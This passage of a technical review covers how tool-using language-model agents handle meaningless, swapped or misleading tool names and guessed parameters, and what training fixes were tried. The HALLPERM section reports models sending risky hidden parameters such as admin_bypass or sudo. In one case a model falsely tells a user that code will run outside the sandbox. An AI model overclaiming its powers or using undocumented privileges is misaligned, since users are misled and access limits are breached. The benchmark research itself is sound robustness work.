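Much of this increase is the price of finding out. Nine of the tools take no parameters, so one call is enough to see what they return. The other 19 need two calls, one to reveal the parameters and one to use them:

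9 + (2 × 19) = 47

An agent that identified every tool during the first task would therefore need 48 actions for that task, including the submission, and 20 for the other four, or 68 in total. Gemini's 80.8 is quite efficient by comparison. Gemini also quickly needed fewer actions as it learned. In the episodes that the researchers analysed task by task, it used about 42 actions on the first task, 16 on the second and fewer than six on the fifth, by which point the meaningless names hardly slowed it down.

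Many of the weaker models stopped long before they had tried everything. In every episode that GPT-5.4 or Gemini 2.5 Pro failed with scrambled tools, the model itself gave the command to end the episode. Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash almost always continued until they ran out of actions.

Some low scores may therefore reflect a lack of persistence more than a lack of ability. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed only 55% of the scrambled episodes when set to reason less before each action, and quit all nine that it failed. At the high reasoning setting, it completed all 20. Quitting lowers the score in a benchmark where trying a tool does no harm. But stopping would be better than guessing if an unknown tool might delete an account.

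### When a name changes its meaning

In OpaqueToolsBench, the benchmark by Hallinan and colleagues, a tool keeps behaving the same way after a model has worked out what it does. Toh and colleagues also tested agents on tools whose names change between tasks. Before each new task, their software picks seven of the 28 tools and moves each one's name to another of the seven. `fn_fc40` may search for files in one task and test network connections in the next. The agent receives no warning, so anything it had learned about those seven names is now misleading.

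An agent can't know that a tool's name has moved until it calls that name, so some calls to outdated names are unavoidable. But an agent can also draw the wrong conclusion from the result. Qwen 3.6 27B had used `fn_fc40` to search for files, and after the names were exchanged, calls to `fn_fc40` returned an empty list. The model decided that the file it wanted might have a different ending, perhaps a number, and kept calling `fn_fc40` with new search patterns. It missed the unfamiliar field labels in the results. Field labels stay with a tool when its name moves, so these showed that the name now belonged to a different tool.

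Qwen made an average of 3.67 outdated calls per task in this condition, compared with 2.75 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 2.33 for Claude Sonnet 5 and 0.93 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. A low count doesn't always mean a model is flexible, since GPT-5.4 Mini made almost no outdated calls but solved no tasks and ended every failed episode early.

The stronger models noticed that something had changed. They then searched widely for the tool they needed, although they could have found it more efficiently with a method that Toh and colleagues call cycle tracing. The method is like looking for Anna after she and six colleagues have moved into one another's offices. You go to Anna's old office and find Ben, so you go to Ben's old office and find Chloe, and then you try Chloe's old office. Because the seven moves form a single loop, you will eventually find Anna.

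Here is a loop of three tools:

| Name | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| `fn_a` | read a file | test a connection |
| `fn_b` | list a folder | read a file |
| `fn_c` | test a connection | list a folder |

An agent that wants to read a file calls `fn_a`, but the labels in the result show that it has tested a connection. The agent's notes list `fn_c` as the old name of the connection tool, so it calls `fn_c` and gets a folder listing. The notes list `fn_b` as the old name of the folder-listing tool, so it calls `fn_b`, which reads the file. Tracing takes two extra calls in this loop of three tools and six extra in a loop of seven.

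The average cost is lower because the agent may not need any of the tools that moved. A task requires four tools, and 21 of the 28 keep their names. The chance that at least one of the four has moved is one minus the chance that all four are among the 21:

1 − C(21, 4) / C(28, 4) = 1 − 5,985 / 20,475 ≈ 0.708

Here C(*n*, 4) is the number of ways to choose four tools from *n*. A full trace reveals the new name of every tool in the loop, so the cost is six extra actions however many of the four have moved. The expected cost is then:

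0.708 × 6 ≈ 4.25 extra actions per task

Trying the other names at random would take about 14 extra calls to find a single tool.

In the four tasks that followed an exchange, Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 23.7 actions beyond the necessary five, and Claude Sonnet 5 averaged 31.9. These are 5.6 and 7.5 times the 4.25 extra actions expected from tracing. The ratios are a little unfair, because the 4.25 assumes that the agent identified all 28 tools during the first task. On average, Gemini had successfully used fewer than 21 by then and Sonnet about 22, so both still had tools to discover. Subtracting the extra actions the same models took in these tasks when names stayed fixed gives a fairer comparison. It leaves about 19 for Gemini and 21 for Sonnet, which is still between four and five times the number expected from tracing.

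The researchers also tested for tracing by checking how often a model, after discovering a changed name, called the next name in the loop within three actions. Gemini did so 11.0% of the time, compared with 10.8% expected from picking at random among the names it knew. Sonnet did so 14.1% of the time, compared with 10.6% for random choice, so it may have followed the loop occasionally. Setting Sonnet to reason more made its searches less repetitive and kept it from running out of actions, but did not make it more likely to trace.

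Real software updates rarely rotate names among seven functions, so an agent that can't solve this puzzle might still cope with an ordinary update. The more practical finding is that Sonnet needed 43 actions for the fifth task when names had been changing, compared with about seven when they were fixed.

### Written notes

Keeping notes might help a model adapt more easily. Toh and colleagues gave four of the models a memory with two parts. One part held what each tool seemed to do and how sure the model was, and the other held the steps that had solved earlier tasks. The software put these notes into the prompt before every action, and the model could change them as it worked.

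Memory helped all four models when names were changing. Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in 60% of episodes with memory, up from 35% without it. Qwen 3.6 27B rose from 25% to 40%, Gemini 3.1 Pro from 90% to 100%, and Gemini 3.5 Flash from 90% to 95%. With all the difficulties combined, Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 20% to 50%. Each episode accounts for five percentage points, so Gemini 3.5 Flash's gain, the smallest, is a single episode.

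The notes contained what Gemini 3.1 Pro needed to trace a tool's old name, but it followed the loop only 12.8% of the time, which is not clearly better than chance. In one transcript, it suspected that the names had changed again and decided to clear its record of what the tools did. The researchers present this as good record-keeping. Clearing the record does remove outdated entries, but only a quarter of the names change at a time, so it probably also removed many correct ones, along with the old names needed for tracing.

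Notes can also preserve a wrong belief. With memory, Qwen's calls to outdated names fell from 3.67 to 2.05 per task, but Sonnet 4.5's rose from 2.38 to 2.76. The researchers suggest that a model can keep relying on old entries if it doesn't update them properly. A note that `fn_fc40` searches for files is the model's own documentation, and it can go out of date.

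## When a tool's name and description disagree

Suppose someone at Maria Silva's company documents `archive_user`. The new description reads: "Takes a user off the active list. Deletes the account after 90 days unless `hard` is true." A model can now tell that it must set `hard` to true to keep the account, but the tool's name still suggests that archiving is reversible. A model that relies on the name will make the same call as before, and the company will lose the account. Several groups have measured how often models follow the name when it conflicts with the description, and some have trained models to follow the description.

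### How a familiar name misleads

An early account of the problem came from Lin, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Hammer*. They noticed that small models trained specifically to call functions did well on some benchmarks and badly on others, and they put much of the difference down to naming. A name is short, so it tends to leave out whatever separates one tool from a similar one. `parse_data`, for example, might parse JSON files in one program and CSV files in another. The researchers describe three ways in which a model can go wrong:

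- **Function names.** A model has learned from its training examples that `fetch_data` reads a user's records from a database. It later meets a `fetch_data` that gets data from an outside service, and picks it for a database request because the name is familiar.
- **Parameter names.** In training, `timeout` was always a whole number of seconds. A new tool expects text such as "10s", and its description explains this, but the model still writes a number.
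- **Naming style.** A model trained on names like `get_weather` becomes less reliable when a developer prefers `GetWeather`.

These cases are hypothetical, but the researchers also tested a small function-calling model, xLAM-1B-fc, on a benchmark called Seal-Tools. When they replaced all the function and parameter names with random strings and left the descriptions alone, the model's score dropped sharply, although the descriptions still contained everything it needed. So the model relied heavily on names. But the test doesn't show what a misleading name does, because a random string gives a model no reason to prefer the wrong tool. Testing that would require giving the wrong tool a name that suits the task.

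### Shuffled names

Ye, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RoTBench*, did this as part of a wider test. They took 105 user requests, each with a list of tools, and prepared five versions of the lists:

- The clean version has sensible names throughout.
- The slight version has spelling mistakes in half of the tool names or half of the parameter names.
- The medium version reverses half of the names or replaces them with random strings.
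- The heavy version, in half of its cases, shuffles all the tool names, so that each tool carries another tool's name above its own correct description. In the other half, it adds required parameters with random names and shuffles parameter names.
- The union version combines one change to the tool names with one change to the parameters.

These are the percentages of cases in which three models of the time, and people, picked the right tool:

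| | Clean | Slight | Medium | Heavy | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 80.0 | 77.1 | 84.3 | 60.0 | 58.1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 75.2 | 59.0 | 69.5 | 56.2 | 53.3 |
| NexusRaven 13B v2 | 73.3 | 76.2 | 72.4 | 62.4 | 56.2 |
| People | 88.6 | 88.6 | 88.6 | 85.7 | 85.7 |

GPT-4's drop to 60% understates what shuffling did, because half of the heavy cases changed only parameters, and changes to parameters barely affected the choice of tool. If GPT-4 scored its usual 80% in that half, it must have scored about 40% with shuffled names:

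(80 + 40) / 2 = 60

The same calculation gives about 83% for people, who evidently read the descriptions.

Reversed and random names did not hurt GPT-4's performance. The medium version is a milder test because it leaves half of the names intact, but the contrast still suggests that a wrong name is worse than a meaningless one. GPT-3.5 was unusual in having trouble with spelling mistakes, which lowered its score by 16 points. Ye and colleagues attribute this to the GPT models' tendency to correct errors. When a model corrects a misspelt tool name, it calls a tool that doesn't exist.

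Tajdini and colleagues ran newer models on RoTBench in 2026, once with the original tool names and once with neutral labels such as `function_01`. They applied each version's changes to whichever names the model saw. In the heavy version with neutral labels, they therefore shuffled labels that had no meaning to begin with. The percentages below count a case as correct only if the tool, the parameters and the values were all right, so they are lower than those above:

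| Model and names | Clean | Slight | Medium | Heavy | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, original | 39.0 | 37.1 | 38.1 | 21.4 | 28.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, neutral | 33.3 | 31.4 | 32.9 | 31.4 | 32.4 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, original | 53.3 | 41.9 | 38.1 | 32.9 | 28.6 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, neutral | 42.9 | 37.1 | 26.7 | 43.3 | 34.3 |

Neutral labels raised both models' scores by about ten points in the heavy version, where the original names misled them. In the clean version, where the names were good, neutral labels lowered one model's score by about six points and the other's by about ten. The margins of error are five to ten points, so the exact sizes don't mean much. But the pattern makes sense, because hiding a name removes misleading information if the name is bad and useful information if it is good.

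Neutral tool names may protect better models too little to justify the loss in accuracy. The largest model in the comparison, a 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 with extra training, scored 46.7% in the heavy version with the original names and 47.6% with neutral ones. In the clean version, neutral names lowered its score from 57.1% to 46.7%.

### A familiar tool with a new name

Names can also cause problems when nobody has put a misleading one in the prompt. In *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Qi, Tang and colleagues (2026) took about 1,000 tasks and, in one test, changed only the name of the correct tool. For example, they renamed `send_email` to `msg_dispatch` but kept its description, "Send an email to a recipient". The new names shared no important words with the old ones, but most still gave a fair idea of what the tool did.

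Llama 3.1 8B called a wrong or non-existent tool in 22.7% of tasks with the original names and 50.4% with the new names. Qwen3.5 9B's error rate rose from 19.4% to 47.5%. Four stronger recent models had error rates between 3.9% and 8.6% with the original names and between 19.6% and 31.4% with the new ones.

This looks inconsistent with the tests by Wu and colleagues, in which small models did well with names like `tool_00` as long as the tools had descriptions. One possible reason is that Wu and colleagues renamed every tool, so no name stood out, while Qi and colleagues renamed only the right one. In one of their tasks, the user wants the exchange rate between the euro and the dollar on 1 January 2022. The right tool is renamed `fx_historical_lookup`, while a tool that gives only today's rate keeps the name `currency_conversion.get_latest_rate`, which looks more like the request.

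But in some tasks, no other tool could plausibly do the job. In the email task, the only other tool searched for recipes, so a model that failed had probably called `send_email`, which was no longer on the list. To test whether models expect particular names before they read the list, the researchers removed the list and had each model write a call anyway, ten times per request. They measured the strength of the expectation as the share of the ten calls that used the most common name, so eight calls to `send_email` would give 0.8. The averages for six models were between 0.61 and 0.78, so models mostly settled on one name without seeing any tools.

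The researchers then compared lists that contained the expected tool with lists that had an equivalent under another name and description. Errors were rare when the expected tool was present, however strong the expectation, but rose steadily with the strength of the expectation when the tool was missing. This is a correlation, and requests with an obvious tool name may differ in other ways from requests without one. Still, it fits the transcripts in which agents kept writing `click` after the shop's instruction to use `press`.

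### Name, description or parameters

Renaming a tool shows that names matter but not how they compare with the other clues. Anbiaee, Dadkhah and Ghorbani (2026), in *When Tool Names Are Not Identities*, varied the clues separately. The task was always to fetch a dataset and store it somewhere. The models had two tools to choose from, the one that the user meant, `data_fetch_and_store`, and a rival from another MCP server. The rival could have the same name or an unrelated one, and parameters that suited the task or didn't. Its description could be the same, a more persuasive version of the same, or unrelated. Four of the combinations reveal the most. The figures are the percentages of 50 attempts in which each model chose the rival:

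| Rival's name | Rival's description | Rival's parameters | Claude Sonnet 5 | DeepSeek V3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.7 Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| unrelated | same | suitable | 0 | 22 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| same | unrelated | suitable | 0 | 28 | 60 | 12 | 40 |
| same | same | unsuitable | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| same | same | suitable | 6 | 100 | 84 | 100 | 100 |

In the first row, the two tools differ only in their names, and four of the five models always chose the one with the sensible name. In the second row, they differ only in their descriptions. The rival's description has nothing to do with datasets, so a model that read it carefully would never choose that tool, but Gemini chose it more than half the time. On average, the models chose a rival with the wrong name 4% of the time and a rival with the wrong description 28% of the time, so names influenced their choices more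 than descriptions did.

Parameters usually mattered more than either the name or the description. When the rival tool had the same name and description but no parameters for the dataset's identifier and destination, no model chose it, which was sensible because it could not have done the job. But when the unsuitable rival had a more persuasive description, DeepSeek V3 chose it in 56% of attempts, and the other four models did so in at most 18%.

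The last row is harder to interpret because the two tools look the same, so a model has no good reason to prefer either. Choosing at random would give 50%, but three models chose the rival every time, so something else must have decided it, perhaps the order of the list. Claude Sonnet 5 usually left the choice to the user.

These results all come from a single task. Anbiaee and colleagues repeated the test in the first row with five unrelated names and got nearly the same result, but a description might have more influence where names are vaguer.

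### Hiding names during training

A model that can succeed in training by recognising names has no reason to learn to read descriptions, so the obvious remedy is to take the names away. This is the opposite of PA-Tool, which gives each tool the name that a model expects. Lin and colleagues call their method function masking. It changes each training example in four steps:

1. Replace the name of every function on the list with a random string.
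2. Replace the parameter names with random strings too.
3. Change the parameters' default values at random and write the new values into the descriptions.
4. Rewrite the correct answer so that it uses the new strings.

A training example might include the function `get_forecast(city, days)`, where the correct call for a three-day forecast in Lisbon is `get_forecast(city="Lisbon", days=3)`. Masking might change the function to `xq7(b2, m9)` and the correct call to `xq7(b2="Lisbon", m9=3)`. The masked names change from one example to the next, so memorising them doesn't help. The model can learn only from the descriptions that `xq7` returns forecasts and that `m9` is a number of days. After training, the model sees ordinary names again.

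Lin and colleagues trained their Hammer models in this way on a public set of about 60,000 examples, plus 7,500 they added in which no function suited the request. They needed the extra examples because training models to choose functions had made them worse at detecting when none was suitable. When the researchers replaced the names in Seal-Tools with random ones, Hammer's performance fell much less than xLAM-1B-fc's.

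Hammer was also more consistent across benchmarks with ordinary names. Averaged over five test sets, Hammer-7B scored 89.7 out of 100 for choosing functions, xLAM-7B-fc scored 72.6, and Qwen2-7B, a general model of about the same size, scored 85.9. Specialised training had apparently left xLAM worse at this than the general model, as one would expect if it had overfitted to the names in its training data. The extra 7,500 examples may account for some of Hammer's advantage, so the scores don't isolate the effect of masking.

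### Training on many kinds of change

Masking removes one clue and leaves others, such as a tool's position on the list. Another approach, which robotics researchers call domain randomisation, is to vary everything that might vary in practice. They train a robot in simulations with many different textures, weights and amounts of friction, so that the real world is more likely to resemble something the robot encountered in training.

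Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to tools in *AgentRobustBench*. They first built a test from 199 tasks and 22 kinds of change, including typing errors in the request, duplicate tools and failed calls. In six of the 22, the tool list contains two versions of the right tool, and the model should use the cheaper or faster one. The description gives the cost or response time, but the name may suggest the opposite. For example, the description of a tool whose name ends in `_Budget` may list a higher price than that of the other version.

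These six changes did the most damage. They lowered accuracy by about 40 percentage points on average across 21 models, compared with less than 5 for typing errors and rewordings. OpenAI's o4-mini fell from 70.9% to 38.3%. The most common mistake was to pick the tool with the economical name in spite of the price in its description, which the researchers call name bias. Size didn't reliably help either. In a family of models called LoopTool, the version with 8 billion parameters lost 42.9 points and the one with 32 billion lost 50.9. (The drops are slightly imprecise because one of the five sources of tasks counts towards the original scores but has no versions with these changes.)

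As a remedy, the researchers took an existing recipe for training a 3-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct calls. They replaced its roughly 4,000 examples with altered ones, drawn evenly from 16 of the 22 kinds of change. The loss from misleading costs and times shrank from 45.0 to 33.1 points, and accuracy on unaltered tasks stayed at about 64%.

Much of the improvement depended on training the model on the same kinds of change it was tested on. The model with ordinary training got 18.8% of the cost and time tasks right. Training on typing errors, rewordings and duplicate tools raised this to 23.0%. Including cost and time changes as well, without enlarging the training set, raised it to 30.3%.

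RoTTuning, a similar remedy that Ye and colleagues proposed with RoTBench, has the same weakness. Qi and colleagues retested it on Llama 3.1 8B, trained with altered tool and parameter names. The training lowered the rate of wrong choices from 50.4% to 35.3% for tools with new names. But it raised the rate from 31.5% to 35.2% on tests with reworded descriptions, and from 38.0% to 43.1% on tests with added tools that had similar names. Nobody can list in advance every change that a tool's maker might introduce, so a remedy that works only for the changes on its list will keep missing new ones.

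### Penalising inconsistent choices

Tajdini and colleagues tried to get around this with cross-interface policy regularization (CIPR). CIPR gives the model the same task with two different lists and penalises it if its choices differ, whereas training on varied lists scores each answer separately.

During training, a program replaces all names with neutral ones, so that `forecast(city, date)` becomes `function_01(arg_01, arg_02)`, but leaves the descriptions unchanged. The program stays in place after training and translates the model's calls back, so the model never sees the real names. With Hammer, the real names return as soon as training ends.

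Second, the program makes a copy of the list in which every tool has a twin that is worse in some way. The twin's description may mark it as slow or out of date, or the twin may lack a parameter that the task needs. The program then gives all the tools neutral names and shuffles their order, so the model can tell a tool from its twin only by reading the descriptions and parameters.

Third, training adds the penalty. Let *q*(*a*) be the probability that the model takes action *a* with the first list, and *p*(*a*) the probability that it takes the equivalent action with the altered list. An action is a call to one of the tools or a reply without a call. The program built both lists, so it knows which actions are equivalent. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

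*D*(*p* ‖ *q*) = Σₐ *p*(*a*) ln( *p*(*a*) / *q*(*a*) )

Take a model with two tools, one for forecasts and one for past weather, and a user who wants tomorrow's forecast. For simplicity, suppose that the model always calls one of them:

| Tool | First list, *q* | New names and order, *p* |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Past weather | 0.1 | 0.4 |

*D* = 0.6 ln(0.6 / 0.9) + 0.4 ln(0.4 / 0.1) ≈ −0.2433 + 0.5545 = 0.3112

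The tools are the same in both lists, so the difference must come from their names or positions. Training pushes *p* towards *q*. At 0.85 and 0.15, the penalty would be only 0.012, and at 0.9 and 0.1 it would be zero.

A twin exists only in the altered list, so its *q* is zero and the formula would require dividing by zero. The program replaces that zero with a tiny number. Suppose this number is 10⁻¹² and the model splits its choices 0.8 for the forecast tool, 0.1 for past weather and 0.1 for the out-of-date twin. The penalty is then about 2.44, nearly eight times as large as in the first example, so even a small tendency to use the worse tool produces a large penalty.

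CIPR applies the formula in two ways. The first takes a finished answer, swaps the neutral names throughout, and compares the model's probabilities at each decision. It leaves out the twins because the reasoning in the answer would not mention them. The second has the model write four new answers for each list, twins included, and compares the averages. Training adds both penalties, with small weights, to the usual objective of getting the task right. Without that objective, a model could be perfectly consistent by never calling any tool.

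### What the penalty adds

Tajdini and colleagues tested CIPR on 2,501 tasks with kinds of change that the models had not met in training. In the two hardest groups, the list contained two equivalent tools, and the familiar name belonged to the more expensive or slower one. In one group, the user asked for the cheaper or faster option. In the other, the user asked only for an account of the available tools before the model went ahead. The table shows the percentage of completely correct calls:

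| Model and training | Original tools | Typing errors and distracting tools | Cheaper or faster tool, requested | Cheaper or faster tool, not requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, standard | 73.3 | 71.6 | 29.3 | 20.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, varied lists | 74.0 | 71.5 | 51.5 | 39.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, CIPR | 74.9 | 72.2 | 53.6 | 42.3 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, standard | 84.8 | 84.2 | 84.8 | 60.2 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, varied lists | 84.8 | 84.1 | 84.2 | 70.7 |
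| Qwen3.5-4B, CIPR | 85.0 | 84.5 | 84.6 | 73.0 |

In their summary, the researchers say that unfamiliar changes cut a trained agent's accuracy by nearly 25% and that CIPR recovers 10.5%. These figures are percentage points, and they fit only the last column for Qwen3.5-4B, where the agent with standard training drops 24.6 points (from 84.8 to 60.2). CIPR recovers 12.8 points in that column. The 10.5 matches the row for varied lists without the penalty, so the summary seems to understate CIPR's gain.

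That column is also the least clear case of a mistake, because both tools do the job and the user never asked for the cheaper one. Where the user did ask, Qwen3.5-4B lost no accuracy even with standard training, but the older Qwen2.5-3B fell from 73.3% to 29.3%.

Most of that model's improvement came from hiding the names. With neutral names and no new training, its accuracy on the requested-option tasks rose from 29.3% to 46.0%. Training on varied lists added 5.5 points, and the penalty added another 2.1. For Qwen3.5-4B, hiding the names without new training lowered the figure in the last column from 60.2% to 52.3%.

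CIPR doesn't teach a model to ignore a misleading name. When the trained Qwen2.5-3B was given the original names again, it chose correctly in 28.7% of the requested-option tasks, compared with 60.5% for the same tasks with neutral names. A version of CIPR raised the AgentLM shopping agent's reward from 5.5 to 76.0 when `search` and `click` were renamed `find` and `press`. When the researchers swapped `search` and `click`, the agent's reward was still zero.

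In other tests, CIPR was no better than simpler training. Qwen3.5-4B scored higher on the altered versions of RoTBench after training on varied lists alone than after CIPR, with either kind of name. In simulated conversations with retail customers, the same model completed 57.3% of tasks after CIPR and 66.7% after standard training, though the margins of error are wide. The penalty may help modestly, but most of the benefit comes from neutral names and from twins that force the model to read the descriptions.

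Qi and colleagues' method, EscapeGuard, intervenes while the model is choosing a tool and doesn't change its training. A small classifier estimates from the model's hidden state whether the listed tools conflict with the model's expectations. If the estimate is above 0.6, the program increases the model's attention to the tools' names and descriptions. For tools with new names, this reduced Llama 3.1 8B's rate of wrong choices from 50.4% to 8.6%, a much larger improvement than any of the training methods achieved in the same tests. EscapeGuard requires access to the model's internals, so a company that rents a model over the internet can't add it.

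### Missing and mistaken descriptions

All these methods make a model rely on the description instead of the name, so they achieve nothing when there is no description. Replacing the names in the original `archive_user` schema with neutral ones would leave only `function_01(arg_01, arg_02)`, which takes a string and a boolean. The model would lose its only clue that the tool has anything to do with archiving.

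Descriptions can also be wrong while the name is right. Zhou and colleagues collected cases from public bug reports. In one benchmark, a tool called `search_onestop_flight` searched for flights with one stop, but its description was about direct flights. A model trained to follow descriptions would use it to look for a direct flight. Another tool's description listed "1h ago" as a time value, and agents copied it, but the code accepted only forms such as "-1h".

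In the flight case, the disagreement between the tool's name and its description was a useful warning that one of them was wrong. A model given only neutral names can't detect such a disagreement.

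## Guessed parameters, values and data fields

Once a model has chosen a tool, it still has to fill in the parameters and make sense of the result. Suppose the office manager asks it to take Maria Silva off the active list, and it correctly settles on `archive_user`. It can still guess wrong about four things:

- Whether a parameter exists. To spare Maria an automatic email, the model adds `notify=false`, but the tool has no such parameter.
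- What a parameter means. The model reads `hard` as "erase instead of hiding", when it really means "keep for good".
- What value a parameter accepts. The model writes `id="maria.silva"`, but the company uses codes such as `u_4821`.
- What a data field contains. The model looks up Maria's record, finds `active: false` and reports that she can no longer log in. In fact, the field only controls whether her name appears in lists.

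A check against the schema can catch an invented parameter or a badly formed value, but not a wrong idea of `hard` or `active`.

### Hidden parameters

Alam, Ahad and colleagues, in *HALLPERM* (2026), tested whether models would use undocumented parameters. They wrote two schemas for each of six tools. The model saw the documented schema, which listed only the basic parameters. The actual schema also had hidden ones, which an imagined server would accept. Some were harmless, such as `units` for a weather tool, but others would have given the model undocumented powers.

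The researchers tested each tool with four requests: a direct order, a hint, a very short order and an emergency. For the file tool, the direct order was to delete all the log files in a folder, and the hint was that the disk was 95% full. They also used two system prompts (instructions that a developer puts before the user's request). Testing 16 models on 6 tools, with 4 requests and 2 system prompts, made 768 runs. The schemas weren't connected to real tools, so no tool calls were executed.

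The researchers calculated two rates. Let *E* be the set of runs, *c* the model's call, *r* the text it wrote with the call, and *P*risky(*t*) the risky hidden parameters of tool *t*:

IPER = (1/|*E*|) Σ 1[ params(*c*) ∩ *P*risky(*t*) ≠ ∅ ]

SRR = (1/|*E*|) Σ φ(*r*, *t*)

The term 1[…] equals 1 if the condition in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The implicit privilege escalation rate (IPER) is therefore the share of runs in which the call included at least one risky hidden parameter. The function φ equals 1 if the text claims or implies a power that one of those parameters would have given. Its average is the semantic risk rate (SRR).

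IPER was 0.78%, or six calls, and SRR was 65.95%. By tool, the percentages were:

| Tool | Risky hidden parameters | IPER | SRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| `run_code` | `sandbox`, `network_access`, `fs_write` | 0 | 100 |
| `send_message` | `bcc`, `forward_to`, `attach_conv` | 3.1 | 89.8 |
| `query_database` | `write_mode`, `admin_bypass`, `raw_sql` | 0 | 84.4 |
| `get_user_info` | `include_private`, `include_tokens` | 0 | 78.9 |
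| `manage_files` | `delete`, `recursive`, `sudo` | 1.6 | about 40 |
| `get_weather` | none | 0 | 0 |

The researchers give no SRR for `manage_files`, but their results for individual models imply roughly this figure. All six calls came from three small open models (Llama 3.1 8B and two versions of Qwen2.5). The eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google never sent a risky hidden parameter.

Those models may still have invented parameters, because IPER counts only guesses that match a hidden parameter's exact name. Writing `unrestricted=true` to escape the sandbox is as much a guess as writing `sandbox=false`, but only `sandbox` was on the hidden list. Alam and colleagues put plausible but wrong names in a separate category, WrongParam, but report no rate for it. Their chart of model behaviour counts every call without a risky hidden parameter as one that used only documented parameters.

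Other evidence suggests that invented names are uncommon in ordinary tasks. *Butterfly Effects in Toolchains* (Xiong, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested four models under 15 conditions and never found invented names in more than 3.7% of cases.

### Powers that the model only claims

The 65.95% is much harder to interpret. One example behind it is certainly a confabulated affordance. A user asked Llama 3.1 8B to run code outside the sandbox, the closed-off area that isolates a program from the rest of the system. The model sent a call with the documented `code` parameter and told the user that the code would run outside the sandbox with direct access to the files. The schema had no option for this, and the imagined server would have run the code inside the sandbox.

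But the experiment made such statements very likely. One of the two system prompts told the model to "try your best to accomplish it using the tool anyway" if a task needed a capability missing from the documentation. The user's request then named the forbidden capability. A model that followed both instructions was too compliant, but it got the idea from the prompts.

The scoring had a related problem. A keyword filter first looked for phrases such as "outside the sandbox", "all users" and "private data", and passed any text that contained one to GPT-4o-mini for the final decision. If the request contained such a phrase, the filter would also pass on a response that merely repeated it. GPT-4o-mini's decisions agreed well with human labels on 100 examples. Even so, the 100% for `run_code` is suspicious. It means that none of the 16 models gave an answer that the judge rated safe in any of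 the 128 runs, although half of the runs had a system prompt that told the model to inform the user if the task was impossible. One possible explanation is that the judge also marked refusals as unsafe when they repeated the user's words.

Some of the claims may have been true. In another published example, a user asked Gemma 3 4B to send a copy of a chat to a backup address without the other person knowing. The model sent a new message to that address and wrote that it would not notify the other participants. The researchers treat this as an unsupported claim of covert forwarding, but a new message to a single address normally doesn't notify anyone else.

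The stricter system prompt told models to use only the listed parameters and never to guess. With this prompt, IPER fell from 0.93% to 0.60%, but there were only six such calls in total, about four against two. SRR rose slightly, from 64.6% to 67.3%, which could be chance because each combination ran only once. It is more surprising that SRR didn't fall, since this prompt no longer encouraged the model to try anyway. Either models kept making false claims despite the instruction, or the judge was reacting to wording that came from the user.

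### Wrong values

Most errors in parameters concern the value. Xiong, Huang and colleagues started by collecting transcripts from ToolLLaMA, a model trained to use tools. Three people sorted the failures until they agreed almost perfectly on five types:

- Missing information: the model leaves out a parameter that the task needs.
- Redundant information: it sets an optional parameter that the user never mentioned, such as a limit on the number of results.
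- Hallucinated name: it writes a parameter that the tool doesn't have, such as `query` when the tool expects `q`.
- Task deviation: it writes a valid value that doesn't fit the task, such as `US` for a user who asked about Australia.
- Specification mismatch: it writes a value in the wrong form, such as `Australia` when the tool expects `AU`.

To find out what causes each type, the researchers collected 600 correct runs from each of four models and changed the input in 15 ways. Six changes altered the documentation by removing the descriptions of required parameters or the examples, borrowing descriptions from unrelated tools, stating the wrong data types, swapping the descriptions of two parameters, or changing the order. Four altered the user's request by deleting the first or last value, replacing a value with a roundabout phrase, or adding distracting details. The other five altered what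 tools returned by renaming fields to `Object_1`, `Object_2` and so on, adding a prefix to identifiers, switching names to one of two other styles, or breaking the data format.

The researchers give no failure rates for unchanged inputs. Changing the order of the descriptions did little harm, so it can serve as a rough baseline here. These are the percentages of cases with each failure:

| Model | Task deviation, order changed | Task deviation, first value deleted | Specification mismatch, order changed | Specification mismatch, wrong type stated |
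|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 20.7 | 58.2 | 2.8 | 23.2 |
| ToolLLaMA-v2 | 13.8 | 55.2 | 2.0 | 21.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 19.0 | 51.3 | 2.3 | 24.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Plus | 9.8 | 41.7 | 0.7 | 20.5 |

When the request no longer contained a value, the models usually made one up. They seldom left the parameter out (missing information stayed below about 10% in these tests). Each conversation had only one turn, so they could not ask for the value. The wrong types are a different problem, because there the models followed incorrect documentation.

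The models apparently matched values to parameters mainly by name, not by description. Suppose a tool's `city` and `date` parameters have their descriptions swapped. A model that followed the descriptions would put the date under `city`, which counts as a task deviation. But swapping raised the task deviation rate by less than one point for GPT-3.5 and not at all for the other three models. Removing the descriptions didn't raise it either, although ToolLLaMA and GPT-4o mini then left out needed parameters more often. Matching by name works well for `city` and `date`, but less well for a name like `hard`.

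Changing the field names in a tool's results to names like `Object_1` had little effect, plausibly because many values are clear without them. A model can recognise an email address or a date whatever the field is called, but it can't tell what `false` or `90` means without a descriptive name.

All four models are old, but newer ones still invent values, some far more than others. *SilentProbe* (2026), a test of public web services as tools for agents, offered 12 models a search tool with 20 parameters for a task that needed three. Over 751 calls, the models filled in 5.4 parameters on average and as many as 17. Two models always filled in at least one parameter whose value they couldn't know, such as the marker a server issues for fetching the next page of results, while five others never did so in 72 calls. One model put an asterisk in every field, apparently to mean "anything", although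 the schema didn't mention this use. When the tool had only the three relevant parameters, the average fell to exactly three. This result supports hiding optional parameters that a task doesn't need.

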